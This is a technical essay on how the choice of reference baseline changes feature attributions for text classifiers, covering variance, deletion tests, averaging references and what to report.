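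A measure of how much explanations vary in one kind of model should not be used to judge another. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that explanations varied with training randomness in a French transformer that classified news articles, but not in a logistic regression on linguistic features, which was less accurate.

For a small LSTM, five retrained copies give ten pairs, which is enough for a rough yardstick. All the copies should use the same reference and be compared with the same measures as in the test, because different measures can miss different changes. The correlation that Loncour and colleagues used does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. For "not a good film", the correlation between the zero-reference and mean-embedding scores is 0.996, although half the signs differ. Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm for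 integrated gradients, so their figures contain no signs.

A change of reference can overturn a finding even if it alters the scores less than retraining does. Unlike retraining, which produces a different classifier, changing the reference gives a different explanation of the same one. If it reverses the sign of the score for *film* in nearly every review, that matters however much the scores vary across retrained models.

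### How many texts the reference set needs

Haug and colleagues distinguish deterministic references, which are the same every time, from stochastic ones. Zeros, padding and a fixed mean embedding are deterministic. Scores computed with a stochastic reference, such as a set of randomly drawn reviews, change from draw to draw, so comparing them with scores from a zero reference includes that noise.

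SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 randomly drawn examples as a reference set. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this suggestion in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random reference sets at each of several sizes and computed DeepSHAP-style scores with each set. The variance of the scores for age, summed over all patients, was 153 with 100 examples per set, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000.

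For a fixed text, the score is an average over $m$ independently drawn references, so its variance should shrink in proportion to $1/m$. The fall from 500 to 1,000 references fits this well, while the fall from 100 to 500 was somewhat steeper.

This gives a way to choose the size from a single pilot run. Score the text against 100 references and keep the separate scores. Let $s$ be their standard deviation for the quantity of interest, and $g$ the gap that has to be clear of noise. The standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{m}$, and keeping two standard errors below $g$ requires

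$$m \ge \left(\frac{2s}{g}\right)^2$$

Suppose that *not* averages −0.5 over 100 reviews with a standard deviation of 0.8 (again invented). The standard error is 0.08, so the sign is secure. Its place in the top two is less certain. If *a*, the word closest to displacing it, averages 0.4, the gap in absolute size is only 0.1. Because the two scores have opposite signs, we can measure this gap by averaging $-\phi_{\textit{not}} - \phi_{\textit{a}}$ over the references. If that quantity also has a standard deviation of 0.8, the set needs at least 256 reviews for the gap to reach two standard errors.

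Yuan and colleagues recommend a pilot run for a different reason, to estimate the running time, which grows in proportion to the size of the set. Going from 100 to 256 reviews would take about 2.6 times as long. If the required size is not feasible, the result to report is that the order of the two words is undetermined. It is also worth drawing two separate sets of the chosen size and comparing them using the same measures as for the references.

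The set's composition also adds noise. If a tenth of all comments are toxic, a random set of 20 will contain two toxic ones on average but could easily contain none or four. Drawing exactly two toxic and 18 non-toxic comments removes this source of variation. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes instead. But a half-toxic set represents a different population, so it counts as a different reference rather than a less noisy version of the same one.

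### From one text to a corpus

A single review can show only that the classifier responded to *not* in that review. Supporting a claim about the classifier in general requires many texts, chosen by a rule such as "200 random test reviews that contain *not*", and checking whether the finding holds for each text with each reference.

Suppose that *not* is among the top five words in 170 of these reviews under zeros and in 150 under padding. The difference looks like 20 reviews, but the paired results could be as follows:

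| | Holds under padding | Fails under padding |
|---|---|---|
| Holds under zeros | 140 | 30 |
| Fails under zeros | 10 | 20 |

The difference between the references is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the reviews. The verdict changes in 40 reviews, twice as many as you would expect from that difference. The finding survives both references in 70% of the reviews, and this is the figure to report.

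It helps to report how agreement varies across texts as well as its average. An average tau of 0.6 could come from texts that are all close to 0.6, or from a mixture of near-perfect agreement and almost none. The median and the results for the worst tenth of texts are more informative than the average alone. Analyzing short and long texts separately also helps, because the reference output can change with length.

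If all 200 texts share one reference set and it happens to contain unusually harsh reviews, their scores all shift in the same direction, and averaging over more texts doesn't remove the error. In the intensive care study, the rankings of the variables summed absolute scores over 13,476 patients but still changed from one reference set to another, even with 1,000 references. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were steadier than the middle. For a corpus, one should therefore redraw the whole set several times and recompute the final figure, such as the 70%, each time.

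If findings about words are unstable, findings about sentences may be more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) computed attributions for long film reviews ten times with each of four transformers. The overlap between runs was higher for sentences than for words, by a median of 5 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. The experiment did not change the reference, so whether sentence findings also hold up better when the reference changes remains to be tested. A claim about the sentence containing *not* is also weaker than a claim about *not* itself.

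### An example of reporting from outside text

An appendix to *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) is a useful example to follow, although it deals with agents instead of words. The paper uses a method equivalent to integrated gradients to divide an indicator of activity on the social network Bluesky among its users. The appendix compares three references for 10,000 users: all zeros, the average user, and each user's own data from the first day. It reports averages over five random seeds.

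| References compared | Jaccard, top 10 | Jaccard, top 100 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and average user | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zero and first day | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Together, the top-10 and tau columns show that the ten most important users are nearly the same across references, while the rest of the ranking depends on the reference. If the table had only the top-10 column, all the references would look interchangeable, and if it had only tau, the first-day reference would seem to have changed the whole ranking. The table is more informative because it includes a reference that disagreed.

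The table doesn't measure changes in the signs or totals of the scores. The indicator depends only on users' average reach, posts and replies, so replacing everyone with the average user leaves it roughly unchanged. Scores against the average user must then add up to about zero, with negative scores for many users, whereas scores against zeros are never negative. Despite these differences, every measure in the first row is 1.00. The paper also describes ranking users by the absolute size of their scores, which should have reversed the order of many below-average users, so the tau of 1.00 probably comes from signed scores.

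Another of its appendices compares effects with their random variation. Between a small, biased sample and the full population, some measures of the top users' share shifted by 55 to 70 percentage points, far more than the spread between seeds. Shifts of 5 to 9 points on another measure were about as large as their spread, and the paper calls them only indicative. A table of word findings could likewise show the spread between draws beside each change.

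*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a shorter format for images, with one line per method giving the mean and range of a quality score over three references. For integrated gradients, the score ranged from 0.16 with a black image to 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input. This format can't replace testing the finding itself, because attributions from two references can get the same score while highlighting different pixels.

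### What each result permits

| Result | What one can claim |
|---|---|
| The finding holds under every reference, by more than the spread between draws | The finding, for these texts, with the references named |
| The order holds but signs change | That one word scores higher than another, but not that a word supports or opposes the class in general |
| The sign holds but the word leaves the top $k$ | The direction of its effect, but not its prominence |
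| Agreement is low overall but the finding holds | The finding, but nothing about the rest of the ranking |
| The finding fails under one reference, by more than the spread between draws | Only a statement tied to a reference, such as "compared with average embeddings" |
| The gap is within the spread between draws | Nothing yet about that reference; the set needs more texts |
| The finding holds under every reference but not in retrained models | A statement about this trained classifier, but not about the data or this type of network |
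| The finding holds in one text but in few others | A statement about that text |

Even the outcome in the first row does not prove that the explanation is correct. Attributions computed with different references can agree and still miss a decisive word, as they did in the planted-word experiment on long film reviews.

A failed test doesn't mean that the scores are wrong. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the reference a failure only when researchers don't state the reference or present the result as independent of it. Otherwise, the method is doing what it should. Researchers can still claim that *not* is among the top two words in "not a good film", as long as they say that they used the zero reference. Whether that reference is right for their purpose is a separate decision.

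## Choosing between references that disagree, and reporting the choice

A finding can hold against the zero reference but fail against a set of real reviews. The two references may correspond to different questions, in which case both results can stand as long as the report identifies the question for each. The choice is harder when the user has settled on one question and two references meant to represent it still disagree.

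### Two right answers about one loan

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) explained why a model rejected a high-income borrower. The model estimates each borrower's risk of default, and Merrick and Taly assumed the lender accepts the 15% of applications with the lowest risk. This borrower's estimated risk was 0.28. They computed Shapley scores against all applicants and then against accepted applicants only.

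| Reference set | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both rows. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the borrower's credit score, income and debts had nothing to do with the rejection. Most of the applicants used as the reference for that row would also have been rejected, and the borrower's credit score, income and debts were presumably similar to theirs.

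Both rows are correct. The first explains why the output is 0.28 rather than 0.14, and the second explains why it is 0.28 rather than 0.05. A rejected borrower probably wants the second explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also objects to explanations of the first kind because there may be no real case with the average output.

### Three users and their references

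The DeepLIFT paper recommends choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The answer depends largely on who is asking. Shrikumar and colleagues also thought that computing scores against several references may sometimes be best.

A developer looking for spurious words wants to see everything the classifier reacts to, including words that are common in the data, so the reference must not contain the words under suspicion. In the fake-news data from the first section, every genuine article came from Reuters. Suppose the agency's name stands at the same position in every genuine article and adds 2.0 (an invented number) to the logit for "genuine" compared with what any fake article has there. The name then scores 2.0 against a set of fake articles, 1.0 against a set that is half fake and half genuine, and 0 against genuine articles, which all contain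 it and so hide the problem completely. A blank-like reference is a safer place to start.

Spurious patterns can also span several words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* cites earlier work in which sentiment classifiers learned to largely ignore a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". If the reference had "8 out of 10" in the same place, *3* would receive all the attribution for the rating. That fairly explains the difference between the two ratings, but the developer needs to know that the classifier relies on ratings at all.

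An auditor explaining one decision needs to compare it with the outcome the person might have had. For an essay that grading software gave a B+, Merrick and Taly would use essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than all the essays. For a post a forum removed, the comparison would be with posts the forum kept, ideally on the same subject. If the set also includes removed posts, the offensive words they share with this one will tend to receive less credit.

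The auditor should fix the rule for drawing this set before seeing any scores. Otherwise, a company under audit could make an awkward word look harmless by filling the set with posts that use it. The auditor also should not use the scores to predict the effect of an edit. Sarpong and Commey list "increasing this input by one unit would change the prediction by its score" among the claims that attributions do not support. To find out whether the post would have stayed up without a certain word, the auditor should run the classifier on the edited post.

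An analyst comparing groups of texts, say the reviews in two magazines, needs one reference for both. If each magazine's own mean embedding is the reference, the average word in each scores zero in an additive classifier, and the harsher magazine looks no harsher than the other. With a common reference $r$, and texts of similar length, the difference between the average totals of groups $A$ and $B$ is

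$$\big[\bar f_A - f(r)\big] - \big[\bar f_B - f(r)\big] = \bar f_A - \bar f_B$$

where $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$ are the classifier's average outputs. The reference cancels from this difference, but it still affects how the difference is divided among the words.

The analyst can also use one magazine's reviews as the reference set for the other's. Doing this in both directions produces the same finding twice, so it should be counted only once. If *superb* in one review is paired with *dull* in the other, the first run might give *superb* a score of 3.0, and the reverse run would then give *dull* a score of −3.0. This happens because swapping text and reference reverses every sign in baseline Shapley values, in integrated gradients, and in DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and averaged multipliers.

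### When the question is fixed

Suppose the developer has decided to compare each text with an absence of information. Zeros and padding are both meant to represent that, but they give different top words.

Sensible-looking highlights are not a good reason to choose a reference, because they may not show what the classifier relied on. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. The images had been altered so that the brightness of the top left corner gave away the digit, and the network relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a neat outline of the digit. Integrated gradients averaged over training images correctly highlighted the corner, though that looks wrong to a reader. Similarly, a reference that highlights *not* and *good* may match the reader's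 expectations without showing which words the classifier used.

### Deletion tests can reward their own reference

A more objective approach is to remove or restore words and measure how the output changes. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring words first, and a good ranking should make the output fall quickly. An insertion test starts with no words and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so the output should rise quickly.

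In most versions of these tests, something has to take the place of the missing words. That is the same choice as the reference. The consequence is easy to prove for the additive classifier from the second section, even if its weights $w_t$ differ by position. Replacing word $t$ with a vector $q$ lowers the output by

$$w_t \cdot (e_t - q)$$

which is exactly the word's attribution with $q$ as the reference. The deletion score is the sum of the outputs after each removal, and lower is better. An early removal counts in every later output, so the best possible order starts with the largest drop. Ranking the words by their attributions against $q$ gives this order, and no other reference can beat $q$ in a test that replaces words with $q$.

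In an invented example, a classifier outputs 1.9 for a three-word text. The words score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 against a reference of zeros, and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 against a reference of padding.

| Reference used for the ranking | Deletion score, words replaced by zeros | Deletion score, words replaced by padding |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Padding | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Each reference scores best on the test that matches it, so if someone runs only one test, the choice of test determines which reference looks best.

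*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that two common versions of the deletion test favour different attribution methods for the same linear model. If zeros replace the deleted inputs, the best rankings come from gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, and occlusion, which scores an input by the effect of removing it alone. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted input, the output changes on average by half that input's weight, whatever the input's value, so the best ranking depends on the plain gradient. The paper starts with the largest gradients, but positive noise raises the output where the weight is positive, so starting with the smallest gives the lowest score. The paper's order would be right for noise that lowers the inputs.

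Their experiments support this. On an image classifier, the deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed with the replacement, and results were similarly unstable on a second type of network. Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any in the network's training data, so the test mostly measured how quickly a method returned the network to familiar input. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not remove the dependence on the replacement.

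All of these experiments used images and compared different methods, not different references for one method. The main support for the claim about references is the linear argument, though an earlier result also hints at it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a blurred image did especially well as the reference when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

A ranking of references may not hold across methods either. In the image experiments of *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, integrated gradients did best with a blurred reference, a guided variant did best with the mean image, and the paper's own method did best with a black image. So a reference that performs best in a test with integrated gradients could be the wrong one for DeepLIFT.

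A replacement that fits the context does not solve the problem. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises a husky in a picture by the snow behind it. If the snow is deleted, software that fills the gap realistically adds more snow, so the evidence remains. Similarly, a language model asked to fill the gap left by *waste* may well suggest another verb of the same kind.

Using several replacements, and ignoring each reference's result on its own replacement, makes the test less circular. For an LSTM, deleting the word is a useful extra test because no DeepLIFT reference corresponds to deletion. But deletion can leave odd sentences, so the reference that does best under deletion should also do best under a replacement other than its own.

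### Faithfulness scores on masked text

Crothers and colleagues show how far such scores can mislead on text. They masked the words of a text in order of attribution until the classifier changed its prediction, and fewer masked words meant a better score. On Wikipedia comments, a BERT and a RoBERTa classifier had almost the same F1 score (a measure of accuracy that allows for unequal classes), at 90.3 and 90.7. Yet BERT changed its prediction after masking of about 70% of the tokens on average, and RoBERTa after about 88%. RoBERTa never changed its prediction for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT.

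About 91% of the comments were harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score arguably reflected reasonable predictions. The masked texts were also unusual input. In short film reviews, masking just two important words moved the model's internal representation far from anything in the training data.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that these scores should not be used to compare models, but they still consider them meaningful for comparing explanations of a single model. Choosing a reference requires only the latter, so their warning does not rule out the tests. It suggests leaving out texts whose prediction no ranking can change, because any difference between references on those texts is accidental.

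### A network with a known answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand so that they would know which inputs matter. Their main network takes an image of coloured patches on a plain background and outputs the colour that covers the most pixels. It counts the pixels of each colour, so every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

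The background colour was a very dark grey, (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255. The faithfulness test required an F1 score of at least 0.5 against the true pixels. Integrated gradients passed with this grey as the reference but failed with black, (0, 0, 0), although few people could tell the two colours apart at a glance. Precision probably fell with black because the background pixels also differ from that reference and can receive credit.

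DeepSHAP found the right pixels in the same network but often gave them the wrong sign, which is a serious weakness for word attributions. It passed when the test ignored signs and failed when the test scored positive and negative contributions separately.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the deletion and insertion tests by comparing each test's ranking of methods with the true ranking. The rank correlation was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion, where 1 means perfect agreement. When they made the network behave erratically on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks tend to do on unfamiliar input, the correlation fell to 0.47 for deletion and to 0.02 for insertion, which is no better than chance.

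The experiment covers only images and simple networks, and its "true reference" exists because the designers decided what counts as background. No one has made that decision for a trained LSTM. The finding that a reference can be close to the right one and still fail does carry over, so a padding vector and the zero vector are not necessarily interchangeable just because the distance between them is small.

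### Planting words in one's own data

The planted-word protocol from the fifth section is less circular, because it doesn't require replacing the planted words with anything. Users can apply it to their own data with a rule that resembles the fault they suspect. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* notes that the planted words can be existing ones, such as *not*, as long as no text in the data contradicts the rule.

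Each rule requires training at least one new classifier, and the control requires another trained on the original data. Several random starts per rule would be better, but three rules with five starts each require 15 classifiers, not counting the control. That is feasible for a small LSTM but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

A network trained on a rule may learn only part of it. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy without using the objects in the centre. If two planted words each give away the label, an LSTM may likewise use only one, and a reference whose attributions leave out the other would then be correct. The rule should therefore make every planted word necessary, and the user should confirm this by testing the network on texts with one of them missing.

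The more basic limit is that the retrained classifier has different embeddings and gates from the deployed one. In the original experiment, the best reference also differed between rules and data sets. A reference that cannot find even a single planted word is a poor candidate for the deployed classifier too, but finding them all doesn't show that a reference will work there.

### Average the references or report the disagreement?

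If none of this produces a winner, averaging looks like a fair compromise. Whether it is one depends on what goes into the average.

Averaging over texts from one population makes sense because the result can be used to answer a question about that population. But as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, the user still has to choose something, in this case a distribution instead of a single input.

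Averaging over zeros, padding and the mean embedding is much harder to defend. In the example "not a good film" from the previous section, *film* scored 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 against the three references. These scores average to zero, which suggests that the classifier ignores the word. The averaged scores add up to the output minus the mean of three unrelated reference outputs, a difference that is unlikely to be useful to anyone.

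Even within one population, an average can hide large individual scores. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average score of only 3 because its positive and negative scores cancelled, yet it had the largest score of any input against more than 60% of the individual references.

One suggested remedy is to group the references by the scores they produce and average the scores within each group. It was tried on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year, to explain why a well-educated person's predicted chance was surprisingly low.

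| Share of references | Average prediction | Score of education | Score of marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 |

Education raised the prediction against 28% of the references and lowered it by almost half against a small group, yet it looks irrelevant in the overall average. More than half of the references were people much like the person being explained. They contributed almost nothing to any score and diluted the effects of the other references.

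The analyst also has to choose the number of groups, and groups formed from the scores can be hard to describe. For text, a simpler first step is to split the reference set by class and report the scores against positive and negative reviews separately.

It seems best to average attributions across references of the same kind, after checking how much the attributions vary, and to report the results for different kinds side by side. Anyone who will act on a word's attribution needs to see whether the references disagree about that word.

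### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (July 2026) propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, the units scored and how the display transforms them, the reference, the meaning of a missing input, the path or sampling method, the mathematical properties that hold, the approximation error and random seeds, a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. They do not present it as an agreed standard. Each of their two worked examples fits into a paragraph.

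The template below includes the checklist items that concern the reference. It adds the reference output, the software version and the alternatives tried, because the checklist has no separate items for them. The example uses "not a good film" again, with invented details.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question and output | The comparison intended, and the class and scale explained | What the words add to an input without words; logit for "positive", −0.8 |
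| Reference | Its kind, and the positions it replaces | Zero vector at all four words; no start or end markers |
| Construction | Source, weighting, sample size and random seed, where they apply | Array of zeros passed in as embeddings |
| Reference output | The classifier's output on the reference, at typical lengths | −0.9 at 4 words, −1.3 at 20 |
| Sum error | The largest convergence delta before any rescaling | Below 0.001 |
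| Software | Library and version, type of recurrent cell, treatment of gates | Captum with its version number; custom LSTM cell; averaged multipliers |
| Display | How dimensions become words, and any rescaling | Signed sum over dimensions, not rescaled |
| Alternatives tried | Every other reference, including those that gave awkward results | Frequency-weighted mean embedding; padding |
| What changed | The findings that failed, and those that held | *Film* turned negative with both; *not* left the top two with padding; *not* scored below *good* throughout |

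The line on alternatives matters most for trust, because someone who tries five references and reports only the one that supports their claim can still fill in every other line truthfully.

Most people who see the coloured words will never see this table, so the display needs a caption that states the comparison. In the example, the caption could read: "Colours show each word's effect compared with an input of the same length that contains no words." Someone whose post was removed would then at least know what the forum had compared it with.
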